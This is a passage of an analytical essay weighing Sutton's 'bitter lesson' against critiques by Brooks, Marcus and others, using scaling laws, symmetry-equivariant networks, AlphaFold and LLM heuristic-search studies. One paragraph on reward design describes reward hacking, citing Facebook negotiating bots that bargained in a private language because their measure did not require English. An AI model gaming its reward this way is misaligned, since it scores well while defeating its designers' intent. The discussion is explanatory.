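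Results in games give some support to this arrangement. MuZero had separate functions for evaluating positions, choosing moves and predicting what would follow, and it learned the content of all three. Sutton told Sequoia Capital that the field had no instances of learning a model and then planning with it, though he suspected that a counterexample existed, and MuZero is one. Javed's narrower version of the claim holds up better, since MuZero looked ahead one move at a time and did not create larger steps of its own. OaK would be the first real test of whether an agent can do that. If it succeeds, Sutton's human-designed outline of a mind will have held up against the bitter lesson because the contents were learned. If a less divided network learns to plan just as well from the same experience, the outline will look like one more piece of built-in knowledge.

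## Whether human knowledge was removed or only moved

Whether OaK's outline counts as built-in knowledge depends on how broadly one defines the term. Sutton uses the term for what researchers know about a domain, such as the value of a rook or the sounds of English. His critics reply that people also put knowledge into network designs, training data and rewards. If so, the winning systems may contain as much human knowledge as the losing ones did, but in different places.

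In *The Next Decade in AI* (2020), the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus describes a plain neural network that learns to copy four-digit binary numbers from the examples 0010, 1000, 1010 and 0100. It copies 1110 correctly but turns 1111 into 1110. Every training number ended in 0. Gradient descent changes a weight in proportion to the input that passes through it, so the weights leading from the last digit never changed, and the network learned to end every answer with 0.

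A designer could fix this by making the network reuse the same weights for each digit, as convolution reuses a filter across a picture. Someone else could add odd numbers to the examples. Either way, a person has supplied the fact that the last digit works like the others, even without writing a rule for copying.

### Brooks's reply to Sutton

The roboticist Rodney Brooks published his reply, *A Better Lesson*, six days after Sutton's essay. Brooks argues that human work has only moved to another part of the system, and he calls it "sleight of hand" to say that AI succeeds without it.

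Brooks begins with convolution, which people had to design. He thought that making a network learn that an object can appear anywhere in a picture would increase the resources needed for training by many orders of magnitude. Vision transformers learn most of this from extra images and can take less computation to train, so Brooks was right about the design work but overestimated the resources needed to do without it.

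Brooks, in *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity* (2025), extends the point to how data is arranged before it reaches a network. A camera delivers its pixels as one long stream, and programmers restore the two-dimensional arrangement before learning starts. In a picture 100 pixels wide, for example, pixel 250 belongs directly below pixel 150. Language models receive text already split into about 50,000 kinds of token. People contributed less here than Brooks suggests. They decided to split text into pieces, but a program chose the pieces using statistics, and training produced the 12,288 numbers that represent each one in GPT-3.

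Brooks's claim that training data also builds in human knowledge has held up best. His example is a network that mistook a stop sign with bits of tape on it for a 45 mph speed limit sign. People know that stop signs are red, and colour constancy lets them see the same red in sunlight and in shade. Brooks argued that collecting and labelling enough pictures to teach a network this would build in knowledge just as much as programming it would. In 2025 he conceded something to Sutton by describing the practice of leaving as much as possible to learning, including colour constancy, as critical to deep learning's success with images.

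Labels matter less than in 2019, since networks such as DINOv3 learn from unlabelled pictures. But AI companies now pay experts to write examples, judge answers and build practice tasks for models already trained on internet text. Contrary Research, which belongs to a venture investor, concludes that human data work has "changed, but never disappeared". *Feeding the machine* reports rough industry estimates of more than $10 billion in one year.

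Labels supply a great deal of human knowledge, but in a different form from hand-written rules. A rule specifies how to reach the right answer, while a label gives only the answer for one picture, and the network has to learn how to reach it. AlexNet, for instance, learned to use edges even though its labels did not identify them.

Brooks also said that most machine-learning problems needed a person to design a specific network. This is less true now, because engineers use transformers for text, pictures and chess. Researchers now put that ingenuity into improving methods that many tasks share, which is expensive. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the AI industry, estimated in 2024 that research staff accounted for 29–49% of the cost of developing models such as GPT-4. It also finds that new training techniques and better data let developers build models for about a third of the cost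 each year. Researchers may be handing some of this work to coding agents. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, OpenAI researchers' use of these agents, valued at list prices, was doubling roughly every month in autumn 2026, although spending figures don't measure how many of the ideas came from the agents.

People still learn from far fewer examples than networks do. Our World in Data puts GPT-4's training text at about 9.75 trillion words. Someone who read 250 words a minute for eight hours a day would need about 220,000 years to finish it. Brooks inferred that something is missing from current methods, and Sutton would agree. But the inefficiency did not stop progress, because developers could obtain the text.

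Brooks correctly predicted that training would become too expensive for university departments. Poleg's *The price of the frontier* shows the most expensive training run costing hundreds of millions of dollars, roughly ten times as much as in 2023. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* reports that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. Emissions have also grown. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* estimates that training Grok 4 emitted the equivalent of 72,816 tons of carbon dioxide. Brooks called this way of making progress unsustainable, but companies have so far continued with it.

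His claim about Moore's law, the long-running growth in what a chip can do, needs qualification. He cited computer architects who thought the doubling time for a single chip was stretching from one year to twenty. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* finds that performance per dollar has grown by 49% a year since 2023, doubling every 1.7 years, which is close to Sutton's 18 months.

Cheaper chips, however, explain only a small part of recent growth in compute. The compute used to train leading language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, while the cost of training has grown 3.5-fold a year. Compute per dollar has grown only about 1.49-fold a year, so most of the increase came from bigger budgets. Sutton's argument rests on falling prices, which at the current rate would increase compute about 54-fold in a decade if budgets stopped growing. At the recent pace, compute would increase nearly ten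 million-fold. Some of the evidence for scaling since 2020 therefore comes from a spending boom that cannot continue indefinitely.

Brooks concludes that researchers should compare everything each solution requires, including human ingenuity. This is a fair way to choose a product, but it doesn't answer Sutton's question of which approach gets furthest in the long run. Brooks shows that people worked hard on the winning systems, but not that the same work would have achieved more if applied to hand-written domain knowledge.

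### Marcus on AlphaZero

Marcus (2018), in *Innateness, AlphaZero, and Artificial Intelligence*, offers a more precise vocabulary. He writes

cognition = *f*(*a*, *r*, *k*, *e*)

where *a* stands for built-in algorithms, *r* for built-in ways of representing things, *k* for built-in knowledge and *e* for experience. A true blank slate would have no *r* or *k* and almost no *a*. DeepMind said that AlphaGo Zero started "tabula rasa", and Marcus shows that it did not. Its designers supplied tree search, convolution, the shape of the board, the rules, and the fact that a Go position keeps its value when the board is rotated. They left rotation out of the chess program because chess lacks that symmetry, a decision that itself required knowledge of chess.

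Marcus compares AlphaGo Zero with DeepMind's earlier program for Atari video games, which had no rules, tree search or game-specific representations beyond the pixels, the score and the joystick moves. He suspects that DeepMind tried that program on Go, found that it failed, and did not report the result. If he is right, AlphaGo Zero owed part of its strength to the structure its designers added.

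Much of this counts against DeepMind's description of its program rather than against Sutton. Tree search belongs under *a*, and search is one of the two methods Sutton recommends. The rules and symmetries are better evidence against him, but DeepMind soon removed the symmetries, and then the rules inside the search, with little or no loss. Marcus had also expected a single system for both Atari and board games to need more built-in machinery than a system for either alone, but MuZero later played both while relying less on the rules than AlphaZero had.

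Marcus's warning about method is stronger. DeepMind kept removing structure until it found a small set that sufficed for two-player games with no chance and no hidden information, which is little evidence about what other tasks need. Marcus would rather start from what infants seem to know. In 2017 he proposed ten things that might be built in, including objects, places, causality and translational invariance (the idea that a thing stays the same when it moves).

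In a debate that year, Yann LeCun, a pioneer of deep learning, replied that none of the ten had to be innate. Marcus points out that LeCun became famous for convolution, which builds in the last of the ten. Developers have since built capable language models without explicitly programming objects, places or causality into them, which supports LeCun's answer more than Marcus expected.

### Closed and open domains

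In 2020 Marcus objected that Sutton's examples all come from closed-ended domains, such as games, object classification and speech recognition. Common sense is open-ended, because nobody can list in advance the situations it has to cover. He tested GPT-2, a language model from 2019, with this problem: "There are six frogs on a log. Two leave, but three join." The model answered seventeen. When a prompt described clothes left at the dry cleaner's and not yet collected, it placed them "at my mom's house". Marcus concluded that a reliable system needs an explicit internal model of the world that it updates as things change, and that more data and larger networks would not be enough.

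Language models now answer such questions easily, mainly because their developers scaled up training, and they do so without the hand-designed world model that Marcus thought necessary. Scaling has therefore largely worked for everyday conversation, the domain he chose as his main counterexample. His complaint that GPT-2's intelligence was "pointillistic", succeeding in many cases and failing in others that looked much the same, still partly applies to current models. The AI Track's *Stanford AI Index 2026 Finds Faster AI Progress, Bigger Costs* reports that AI agents solved 93% of a set of cybersecurity problems, while leading models read clock faces correctly only about half the time, compared with roughly 90% for people.

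Driverless taxis now operate in cities with human help. By November 2026 Waymo's were giving more than half a million rides a week, according to Fortune's *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (2026). In *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions* (2026), Brooks describes people who answer passengers' calls, others who send a car instructions remotely, such as to ignore a traffic light that has lost power, and gig workers who come to shut doors that passengers leave open.

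AI has made hardly any progress on physical work in ordinary homes. The AI Track reports that household robots have a 12% success rate on real household tasks. Brooks, who co-founded a company that has put 55 million cleaning robots in homes, knows of no robot that can reliably help an elderly person out of bed or carry a parcel from a van to the inside of a front door.

Brooks himself blames missing data for these failures, so they do not show that robots need more built-in knowledge. Engineers have recorded sound and pictures for over a century, but they have no comparable way to record touch. A human hand has about 17,000 touch receptors of the most sensitive kind. In an experiment at Umeå University, a woman took seven seconds to pick a match from a box and light it, and about four times as long once researchers had numbed her fingertips. Companies that train robots on video alone leave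 out touch. Better sensors might let general methods succeed here too, though people would have to design the sensors.

### Can anything refute the lesson?

Defenders of Sutton's claim can explain away counterexamples in several ways. If a hand-built system is ahead, they can say that not enough time has passed, since general methods win only "ultimately". Nielsen notices that they can also exclude counterexamples from AI. Nobody builds pocket calculators with deep learning, for example, but a defender may answer that calculators aren't AI. If "AI" means the problems that explicit programming handles badly, though, explicit programming will do worse by definition.

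A third route is to call whatever wins "general". *Does the Bitter Lesson Have Limits?* (2025) cites Stockfish, the leading chess engine, as a counterexample because it is not a general method. A defender of the lesson could equally cite it as confirmation, because it searches millions of positions and learned its evaluation from data. If either description can be chosen after the result is known, Stockfish can't be evidence for or against the lesson.

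Researchers could build a better test from Sutton's claim that human knowledge tends to make a method less able to benefit from computation. The claim is about how performance changes as compute grows, so they can check it without deciding what "general" means. They would choose a component that encodes human knowledge, a measure of success and a range of compute in advance, then train systems with and without the component across that range. The component fails the test if it limits how much performance improves with extra compute.

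Suppose a plain system halves its errors each time compute grows fourfold. Adding either component A or component B halves the errors at the start. A does not change the rate of improvement, but B contains a mistake that no training can correct.

| Compute | Plain system | With A | With B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 20% | 20% |
| 9 | 13% | 7% | 13% |
| 100 | 4% | 2% | 11% |

A and B would score equally in a small study, but only B behaves as Sutton says human knowledge does. The forum post *The ‘Bitter Lesson’ is Wrong* defends hybrids with a familiar example of A from sorting programs. Quicksort is fast on long lists, and programmers routinely add a different method for very short ones. The addition saves time and doesn't slow quicksort down as lists grow.

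**Convolution** passes the test as far as anyone has tried it. Convolutional networks matched vision transformers even when trained on billions of images. Convolution could still become a limit with more data, and it would then fail the test.

Only some **data curation** scales with computing power. A program that removes duplicates and junk from a collection of text can process more text as computers get faster, but paying experts to write examples does not get cheaper as computing does. A model that only imitates those examples is limited by their number and quality. If it starts from them and then learns from results it can check, as AlphaGo did, the limit may disappear.

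Reward design can fail through *reward hacking*, in which a system scores well without doing what the designers wanted. A system that searches harder is more likely to find a way to do this. *The Wrong Classroom* (2019) describes Facebook's negotiating bots, which were supposed to learn to bargain in English but struck deals in a private language because the measure did not require coherent English. In interviews by Epoch AI, people who build practice tasks for language models consistently named reward hacking as a top concern and said that quality was hard to maintain as the number of tasks grew. A win at Go or a computer-checked proof is a much safer reward because the score and the goal are almost the same thing.

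**Tool scaffolding** is the software around a language model that lets it run code, search files or call other programs. Whether this software is likely to hold back a stronger model depends on how much of the method it fixes in advance. A calculator saves the model work without restricting how it approaches a problem. A script that makes it follow the same six steps for every customer complaint may help a weak model, but it stops a stronger one from finding a better order. This prediction is based on the design, and confirming it would take trials with successive models.

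The test supports the narrower claim that people moved much of their knowledge, rather than removing it, to places where it does less to limit what a larger system can learn. Brooks is right that the knowledge is still there, but moving it made a difference, as Sutton argues.

### Knowledge and specialisation

A general method can produce a specialised system, such as an AlphaZero network that plays only chess. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, which LeCun co-wrote, can therefore accept that designers' domain knowledge matters less as compute grows and still argue against building one system for everything.

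The argument for specialising starts from limited resources. A system that learns many tasks has less capacity for each, and unrelated tasks can require opposite changes to the same parameters, so learning one damages performance on another. Some large models already specialise internally by sending each input to a small part of the network. The paper also cites the "no free lunch" theorem, according to which, roughly, no learning method beats the others when averaged over every possible problem. The theorem is weak support because real problems are not a random sample of all possible problems and may have a lot in common.

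The paper's main example is AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins. But by the paper's own account, AlphaFold's designers also made architectural choices to suit the task, so its success doesn't show whether specialisation or built-in knowledge was responsible. Translation is evidence against specialisation, since general language models overtook the specialised networks, probably because skill at one kind of writing helps with another. Specialisation should help most where tasks have little in common, such as predicting protein shapes and folding laundry. It narrows what a system can do, but it need not limit how much extra compute improves performance on the chosen task, so it is compatible with the bitter lesson.

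### A fairer sample of cases

Sutton drew his main examples from four fields in which search and learning had already outperformed other methods. *The Wrong Classroom* suggests why such fields come to mind first. Researchers took up chess as a measure of intelligence because they assumed a machine would have to think like a person to master it. They needed a task with a clear score, which search and learning also need. Fields with long, well-measured records of progress will therefore tend to suit search and learning.

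A fair history would choose its cases before looking at who won, and would judge each one at a date set in advance. The date matters. Nielsen guesses that AlphaZero's approach would have lost badly to Deep Blue on the hardware of 1997. The sample would have to include:

- General methods that used a lot of compute and failed. Marcus warns that machine-learning researchers, like psychologists before them, leave many failures unpublished.
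- Hand-built systems that failed, such as the speech system Hearsay-II, which count in Sutton's favour.
- Hand-built systems that still do their job. Nielsen names operating systems. Language models now write a good deal of software, but what they write is still explicit code and not a network that imitates an operating system.
- Problems that people advanced by understanding them. In factoring large whole numbers, Nielsen says, better algorithms have contributed far more than faster computers.
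- Scientific problems with a known structure. The physicist Kyle Cranmer, whom Nielsen quotes, says that some calculations in particle physics are nearly hopeless for ordinary deep learning but work once researchers build in the symmetries of the theory.
- Physical and open-ended tasks, including the ones where every approach has done poorly so far.
- Comparisons on equal terms. The encyclopedia entry *Bitter lesson* describes a study of reinforcement learning in which general techniques for stabilising training did significantly better than techniques invented for that field, across a variety of environments.

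Danilo Rezende of DeepMind, also quoted by Nielsen, thinks the lesson "applies more to domains where domain knowledge is weak or hard to express mathematically". A fair sample would probably support that version of the lesson. Nobody can write down exactly what a cat looks like or what makes a Go position strong, so hand-written descriptions contain errors that more compute cannot remove. But physicists can state the symmetries of a theory exactly, so building them into a network does not hold it back as computers get faster.

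## Why general methods overtake, and when they do not

An assumption that is slightly wrong does little harm to a small system but limits a large one. Suppose *y* = *x*² for *x* between 0 and 1, and a designer builds in the assumption of a straight line. With five noisy measurements, the line may well predict better than a flexible curve, which would bend to follow the noise. With five million, the flexible curve comes very close to the truth, whereas the best possible line, *y* = *x* − 1/6, still has a typical error of about 0.075, which no amount of data or compute can reduce.

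This is probably the simplest explanation of why the gains from built-in knowledge level off, and it doesn't apply to a true assumption.

### An invented example

The following numbers are invented. Let *C* be the compute available, with *C* = 1 for a small project today. A hand-built method and a general method have these errors:

- Hand-built: 0.10 + 0.20 · *C*^(−1/2)
- General: 0.01 + 0.60 · *C*^(−1/4)

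The first number in each formula is a floor that no amount of compute removes, and the second term shrinks as compute grows. A third method, also structured, rests on an assumption that happens to be true. Its error is 0.01 + 0.30 · *C*^(−1/4), so it has the same low floor as the general method and half as much error above that floor.

| Compute *C* | Hand-built | General | Structured, true assumption |
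|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.300 | 0.610 | 0.310 |
| 100 | 0.120 | 0.200 | 0.105 |
| 1,590 | 0.105 | 0.105 | 0.058 |
| 10,000 | 0.102 | 0.070 | 0.040 |

The general method starts with twice the error of the hand-built one and matches it near *C* = 1,590, after about 10.6 doublings of compute. If compute doubles every two years, that takes about 21 years, longer than most researchers work on one problem. If it doubles every six months, it takes about five. Recently, the price of computation has halved in a little under two years, and the compute behind leading language models has doubled in a little under six months.

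The date of the crossing depends heavily on the floor. If the designers of the hand-built method halved its floor to 0.05, the crossing would move to about *C* = 46,000, nearly five doublings later. So a researcher could be quite sure that a general method will win and still misjudge the date by a decade.

The general method never overtakes the structured method whose assumption is true. To match it, the general method needs 16 times as much compute at every scale, which is only four doublings. But the difference between their errors shrinks from 0.30 at *C* = 1 to 0.03 at *C* = 10,000, and at some point it may be too small to justify an engineer's time. The structured method also loses its advantage if it runs 16 times slower on real hardware.

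### Measured scaling laws

Real learning curves often have this shape. A scaling law is a measured relationship between a model's error and its compute, data or size. In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI found that the error of language models falls as a power law over many orders of magnitude. Ten times the compute lowered the error by about 11%. The network's proportions, such as its depth relative to its width, mattered little compared with its size, which fits Sutton's view well.

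In 2022 Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind fitted a more useful form:

*L* = *E* + *A* / *N*^*α* + *B* / *D*^*β*

Here *L* is the error in predicting the next token, *N* is the number of parameters and *D* is the number of training tokens. *E* is the error floor, which remains because text is partly unpredictable. The estimated values are *E* = 1.69, *A* = 406, *B* = 411, *α* = 0.34 and *β* = 0.28.

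DeepMind's earlier model Gopher had 280 billion parameters and learned from 300 billion tokens, so the formula gives 1.69 + 0.05 + 0.25 = 1.99, with most of the avoidable error due to too little data. For Chinchilla, which had 70 billion parameters, learned from 1.4 trillion tokens and used a similar amount of compute, it gives 1.69 + 0.08 + 0.16 = 1.93, and Chinchilla did prove to be the better model. Kaplan's group had advised spending a tenfold increase in compute mostly on size, with a model about five times larger and less than twice as much text, whereas Hoffmann's group advised increasing both about threefold. The constants are less certain than they look, since researchers at Epoch AI refitted the same experiments in 2024 and put the floor at 1.82 rather than 1.69.

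The formula assumes that every token is new, a condition that is becoming harder to meet. Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that people have produced about 300 trillion tokens of usable public text and that developers would exhaust it between 2026 and 2032. Niklas Muennighoff and colleagues found in 2023 that up to four passes over the same text were nearly as good as fresh text, but that further passes helped less and less.

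Ngo and Ravanbakhsh (2025), in *Scaling Laws and Symmetry, Evidence from Neural Force Fields*, show how the scaling law breaks down when data runs out. They trained networks to predict the energy of a molecule and the forces on its atoms. When they trained a plain network for 100 passes over 1% of their molecules, its error followed a power law at first and then departed from it. Rotating each molecule at random before each pass restored the power law. Physicists know that a molecule's energy doesn't depend on its orientation, so each rotated copy was a valid new example. Text has no exact equivalent of these rotations.

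Until recently, many researchers also believed that a better network design lowers the whole curve by some factor but doesn't change how steeply it falls. If so, built-in structure would be worth at most a fixed multiple of compute. Studies of symmetry have tested this belief most directly.

### Networks with built-in symmetry

A network *f* is equivariant to a symmetry if transforming its input transforms its output in the same way:

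*f*(*g* · *x*) = *g* · *f*(*x*)

If a network predicts that a force pushes an atom east, it should predict a push to the north once someone rotates the molecule a quarter turn to the left. An equivariant network does this exactly, before any training. An ordinary network has to learn it from examples, though people can create more examples by rotating the ones they have, a technique called data augmentation.

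*Does equivariance matter at scale?* (Brehmer, Behrends and colleagues, 2024) compared an ordinary transformer with an equivariant one of similar design at predicting how simulated solid objects move as they fall and collide. Training budgets ranged from 10¹⁶ to 10¹⁹ arithmetic operations, and the equivariant network had about half the error at every budget. At the measured rate of improvement with compute, the ordinary network would have needed roughly 13 times as much compute to catch up. Both networks also used some hand-designed structure, including a rule that objects stay rigid, which improved results substantially in early tests.

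Their curves fell at about the same rate, so symmetry was worth a roughly constant factor, as in the invented example. The fitted formulas, 1.03 / *C*^0.268 for the ordinary network and 0.14 / *C*^0.236 for the equivariant one, would cross near 10²⁷ operations. This crossing means little because the two exponents are the same within the margin of error and it lies a hundred million times beyond the largest budget in the experiment.

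Data augmentation let the ordinary network match the equivariant one when data was scarce and the ordinary network could make thousands of passes over it. When data was plentiful, augmentation made no difference and the equivariant network stayed ahead. This contradicts the usual expectation that built-in structure matters only when data is scarce.

Ngo and Ravanbakhsh found a stronger effect. In their study, error fell more steeply with scale in networks with more geometry built in, so the advantage of those networks grew.

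| Network | Geometry built in | Compute exponent | 100 times the compute divides the error by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain message-passing network | None | 0.14 | 1.9 |
| EGNN | Directions in space | 0.17 | 2.2 |
| GemNet-OC | Distances and angles among four atoms | 0.26 | 3.2 |
| eSEN | Higher-order descriptions of shape | 0.40 | 6.4 |

The four networks differ in more than symmetry, so the table alone doesn't establish that symmetry explains their results. Cleaner evidence comes from within eSEN, whose error fell more steeply when Ngo and Ravanbakhsh raised the order of its geometric descriptions from 2 to 4. They also trained the plain network with a penalty for breaking the symmetry, which took about six times as much compute per run and left the slope unchanged. Their evidence suggests that the symmetry has to be built into the network to get the benefit.

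*Transformers Discover Molecular Structure Without Graph Priors* (2025) provides good counter-evidence from the same field. It describes an ordinary transformer with a billion parameters, trained on four million molecular examples with the same number of operations as a six-million-parameter eSEN. The transformer was about as accurate as the eSEN and ran faster. It also learned rotational symmetry almost completely, with a similarity above 0.99 between its predictions for a rotated molecule and the correctly rotated predictions.

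The two results are less contradictory than they seem. Ngo and Ravanbakhsh could not get ordinary transformers to train stably, so they used a message-passing network as their plain model, in which atoms exchange information mainly with their neighbours. Some of its poor scaling may come from that design. The transformer result compares the approaches at only one budget, so it doesn't show which improves faster with scale. In the experiments in *Learning Inter-Atomic Potentials without Explicit Equivariance* (2025), larger transformers trained with plain augmentation did worse than smaller ones, while a method that trained the network's internal representations to respect rotation worked much better. It is still unclear whether molecular networks need built-in symmetry at large scale, but none of these studies suggests that building in a true symmetry creates a floor.

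### How a correct constraint can still cost too much

In *Training Dynamics of Learning 3D-Rotational Equivariance*, Shen and colleagues (2025) found that ordinary networks learn rotation more easily than they learn the main task, and that imperfect symmetry adds little to their error at any stage of training. They also note that equivariant networks can run 10 to 100 times slower than ordinary ones, partly because engineers have spent less effort on optimising their code. A 13-fold saving in arithmetic doesn't make up for a 100-fold loss of speed. Brehmer's group counted idealised operations rather than hours, and warned that two of their models with the same count could differ tenfold in training time. Ngo and Ravanbakhsh measured hours, and in their tests the more structured networks still had steeper slopes.

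*The Bittersweet Lesson* (2025) gives another reason, which is that a correct constraint can make training harder. Suppose the right answer is the point (1, 0), and the designer correctly builds in that it lies on the circle of radius 1 around the origin. The learner starts at (−1, 0), and its error is the squared distance to the answer. Without the constraint, gradient descent goes straight through the middle of the circle to the answer. With the constraint, it can only move along the circle, and the error has no slope in that direction at the starting point, so it doesn't move. A small nudge would get it going, though slowly at first.

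The constraint in this example removes only wrong answers, but the learner could have passed through some of them to reach the right one. Real networks have millions of parameters and many more routes to a good answer, so they rarely get stuck this completely. Still, several groups have found that relaxing exact symmetry improves learning. *Learning (Approximately) Equivariant Networks* (2025) proposes introducing the constraint gradually, by solving an easier problem first and then following its solution through a series of harder ones. In the circle example, the learner could cross the middle early in training but would have to return to the circle by the end.

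This refines Sutton's claim that human knowledge complicates a method. A false assumption limits what a system can ever learn, while a true one may only slow the system down, and better code or a better training schedule can make up the lost speed.

### AlphaFold 2 and AlphaFold 3

Google DeepMind's AlphaFold is the best-known case of designers removing geometric structure from a working system. *Highly accurate protein structure prediction with AlphaFold* (Jumper, Evans and colleagues, 2021) introduced AlphaFold 2. The system represented each amino acid, the building block of a protein, as a rigid frame with a position and orientation, and described its side chain by the angles at which it twists. Its designers also tuned penalties for chemically impossible shapes.

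AlphaFold 3 drops the frames, the twist angles and all equivariant processing. It works directly on the coordinates of atoms, as Abramson, Adler and colleagues (2024) explain in *Accurate structure prediction of biomolecular interactions with AlphaFold 3*. During training, the network learns to recover known structures from versions with random noise added. To make a prediction, it starts from noise and removes it step by step. It learns about orientation from randomly rotated and shifted examples. A 2024 review, *How the technologies behind self‐driving cars, social networks, ChatGPT, and DALL‐E2 are changing structural biology*, remarks that the new structure module drops almost everything that people had credited with AlphaFold 2's success.

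AlphaFold 3's simpler design was more accurate on proteins and could also handle DNA, RNA and small drug-like molecules. Abramson's group had already noticed that removing most of the complexity of AlphaFold 2's structure module reduced accuracy only modestly. They wanted a system for nearly all biological molecules, and frames designed for amino acids made this harder. So the old design limited the system's scope more than its accuracy on proteins.

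AlphaFold 3 still has considerable structure built into its network. Its 48-block core, which is largely unchanged, maintains a table with an entry for every pair of molecular building blocks and updates the entries in triangles. If A is 5 units from B, and B is 5 from C, then A and C can be at most 10 apart, so information about two sides of a triangle is useful for the third. The designers removed the geometric constraints on how the network describes a shape but kept those that determine which things it compares.

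Removing the geometry also caused problems. Many molecules come in mirror-image left-handed and right-handed versions, and AlphaFold 3 got the handedness wrong in 4.4% of cases on one benchmark, even though it received the correct version as an input. It sometimes places atoms on top of each other. It also predicts ordered structure in regions that have none. To reduce this error, Abramson and colleagues trained it partly on predictions from an earlier version of AlphaFold, which represents such regions as long, loose ribbons, so AlphaFold 3 learned some of the older system's behaviour from its training data.

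Later folding systems provide evidence for both general and specialised designs. *SimpleFold* (2025) uses only general-purpose transformer blocks, without the triangles or the table of pairs. With 3 billion parameters, it is competitive with the best systems on standard tests. But it learned from experimental structures and about 9 million distilled ones, which are predictions of earlier models, so its training data carried over much of what the specialised models had learned. *SeedFold* (2025) keeps AlphaFold's core but makes it wider and uses a version of the triangle computation that needs less compute. It outperformed AlphaFold 3 on single proteins and protein complexes.

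The dispute now extends to the input. AlphaFold compares a protein with related sequences from other species, because two positions that change together during evolution are often in contact. According to the notes for a May 2026 episode of the podcast Latent Space, this comparison made AlphaFold 2 effective but hurts generalisation, for instance to antibodies, which lack useful relatives. AlphaFold 3 is designed to rely less on the comparison, but it is still less accurate for proteins with few known relatives. Its accuracy on antibodies is markedly better than AlphaFold 2's, and it kept rising with more search, as users generated and ranked up to 1,000 candidate predictions.

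### Simple loops against designed search

Human designers now make a similar choice when they build software around a language model. Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested in *SimpleEvol* whether elaborate software helps a model invent heuristics, which are quick rules for problems too hard to solve exactly. In the travelling salesman problem, for example, a salesman must visit every city once and return home by the shortest route. A heuristic might be "go to the nearest city you haven't visited". The model writes such a rule as a short program, a computer tests it, and the process repeats.

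Earlier systems organise this process as a kind of artificial evolution. They keep a population of programs, prompt the model to combine or mutate some of them, and sometimes prompt it to reflect on the results in a separate step. SimpleEvol uses a single loop in which the model proposes a program, receives its score and proposes another. After every five attempts, the model writes a short summary for its own use, and the best program so far stays in its context.

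Zhu and colleagues ran each system with ten language models and let each run test 820 programs. They also gave each system a handcraftedness score by counting its separate control parts and the kinds of request it makes to the model, then adding a small amount for the number of requests. The table gives results for the travelling salesman problem with two of the models. The gap is how much longer the routes were than near-optimal ones.

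| System | Handcraftedness | Gap with GPT-4o-mini | Gap with GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleEvol | 6.0 | 13.86% | 6.91% |
| FunSearch | 6.9 | 14.58% | 7.73% |
| EoH | 8.9 | 17.65% | 8.59% |
| ReEvo | 9.1 | 14.24% | 10.05% |
| MCTS-AHD | 10.2 | 12.43% | 9.75% |

MCTS-AHD, the most elaborate system, ranked first with the weaker model and second to last with the stronger one. The same reversal occurred on a delivery problem with several vehicles. With GPT-4o-mini, MCTS-AHD scored 4.61% against SimpleEvol's 5.92% (lower is better), but with GPT-5-mini it scored 3.71% against 2.97%. The systems changed places as in the invented example, this time with a more capable model rather than more compute. The designed steps seem to have guided the weaker model, which planned badly, but constrained the stronger model's better planning.

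The study's main result is less secure than this reversal. Zhu's group found that SimpleEvol's performance rose most steeply with a model's general ability on both problems. But they defined performance as 1 divided by the gap, which magnifies improvements when the gap is already small. EoH and SimpleEvol both roughly halved their gaps on the travelling salesman problem, yet SimpleEvol's slope was 2.19 and EoH's was 1.51. SimpleEvol's lead over ReEvo and MCTS-AHD doesn't depend on this choice, since those two reduced their gaps by only 29% and 22%. Its lead over FunSearch, the next simplest system, is the least certain, with a probability of 86% on one problem and 79% on the other in a statistical check.

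Two further findings limit the case for simplicity. First, the simple loop still depends on some human design. With a small model and 50 cities, removing the reminder of the best program so far raised the gap from 10.0% to 14.6%, and summarising every ten attempts instead of every five raised it to 12.9%. Second, on a standard set of factory-scheduling problems unlike those used for the search, stronger models tended to produce worse heuristics in every system, simple or elaborate. The heuristics had apparently fitted the search problems too closely.

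The winning programs contained a lot of specialised structure. GPT-4.1-nano's best rule was a weighted version of "go to the nearest city". GPT-5-mini's began by computing a minimum spanning tree, the shortest set of roads that connects all the cities, and then estimated the penalty for delaying each visit. The general method built these intricate programs from ideas that mathematicians had published long ago. Sutton wants designers to leave this kind of content to the search.

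### The case for hybrids

*The 'Bitter Lesson' is Wrong* argues that researchers discard useful ideas as soon as scaling catches up with them, when they could combine those ideas with scaling. The author translated Korean songs without knowing the language by looking up words and short phrases in Google Translate, then asking which were nouns, which were verbs and what a singer was likely to mean. The results were far better than Google Translate's own translations. General language models have since become very good translators without anyone supplying those questions, so the advantage in this example was temporary. Combining ideas with scaling may still be right in principle, because a combination can use whichever part is stronger at a given scale.

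Whether a combination of human knowledge and learning lasts depends on whether data can correct the human part. Suppose a planner starts with an estimate of 10 minutes for a delivery that takes 14 on average. If the estimate is fixed, the error stays at 4 minutes. If the planner instead gives the estimate the weight of 20 observations and averages it with real ones, the estimate rises to 12 after 20 deliveries and 13.96 after 2,000. Both versions help when there are no deliveries to learn from, but only the fixed estimate leaves an error that more data can't reduce. Similarly, a hint in a prompt or a set of human games at the start of training may do less harm than a step the system can never skip.

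The other argument for hybrids is economic. *Does the Bitter Lesson Have Limits?* notes that Stockfish runs on a phone, and that slightly lower accuracy at a fraction of the cost is often the better choice. It also cites a "hierarchical reasoning model" with 27 million parameters, thousands of times fewer than a large language model. Its developers reported 40.3% on ARC-AGI-1, a test of visual puzzles, ahead of several large models. OpenAI's o3 had reached its high score on that test at a reported cost of about $30,000 per puzzle. In August 2025 the test's organisers checked the small model on hidden puzzles and it scored 32%, still remarkable for its size. But an ordinary transformer of the same size did nearly as well as the hierarchical design. Most of the gain came from letting the network revise its answer repeatedly, which is a general method.

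Hybrids may work better in specialised engineering. Rozanov, Dutta and colleagues (2026), in *The FIL Hypothesis*, conclude that inductive biases help with kernel engineering, which means writing the low-level routines that do a program's heaviest calculations. A chip's physical design is fixed and documented, so a person can describe it accurately.

### When designed structure keeps its advantage

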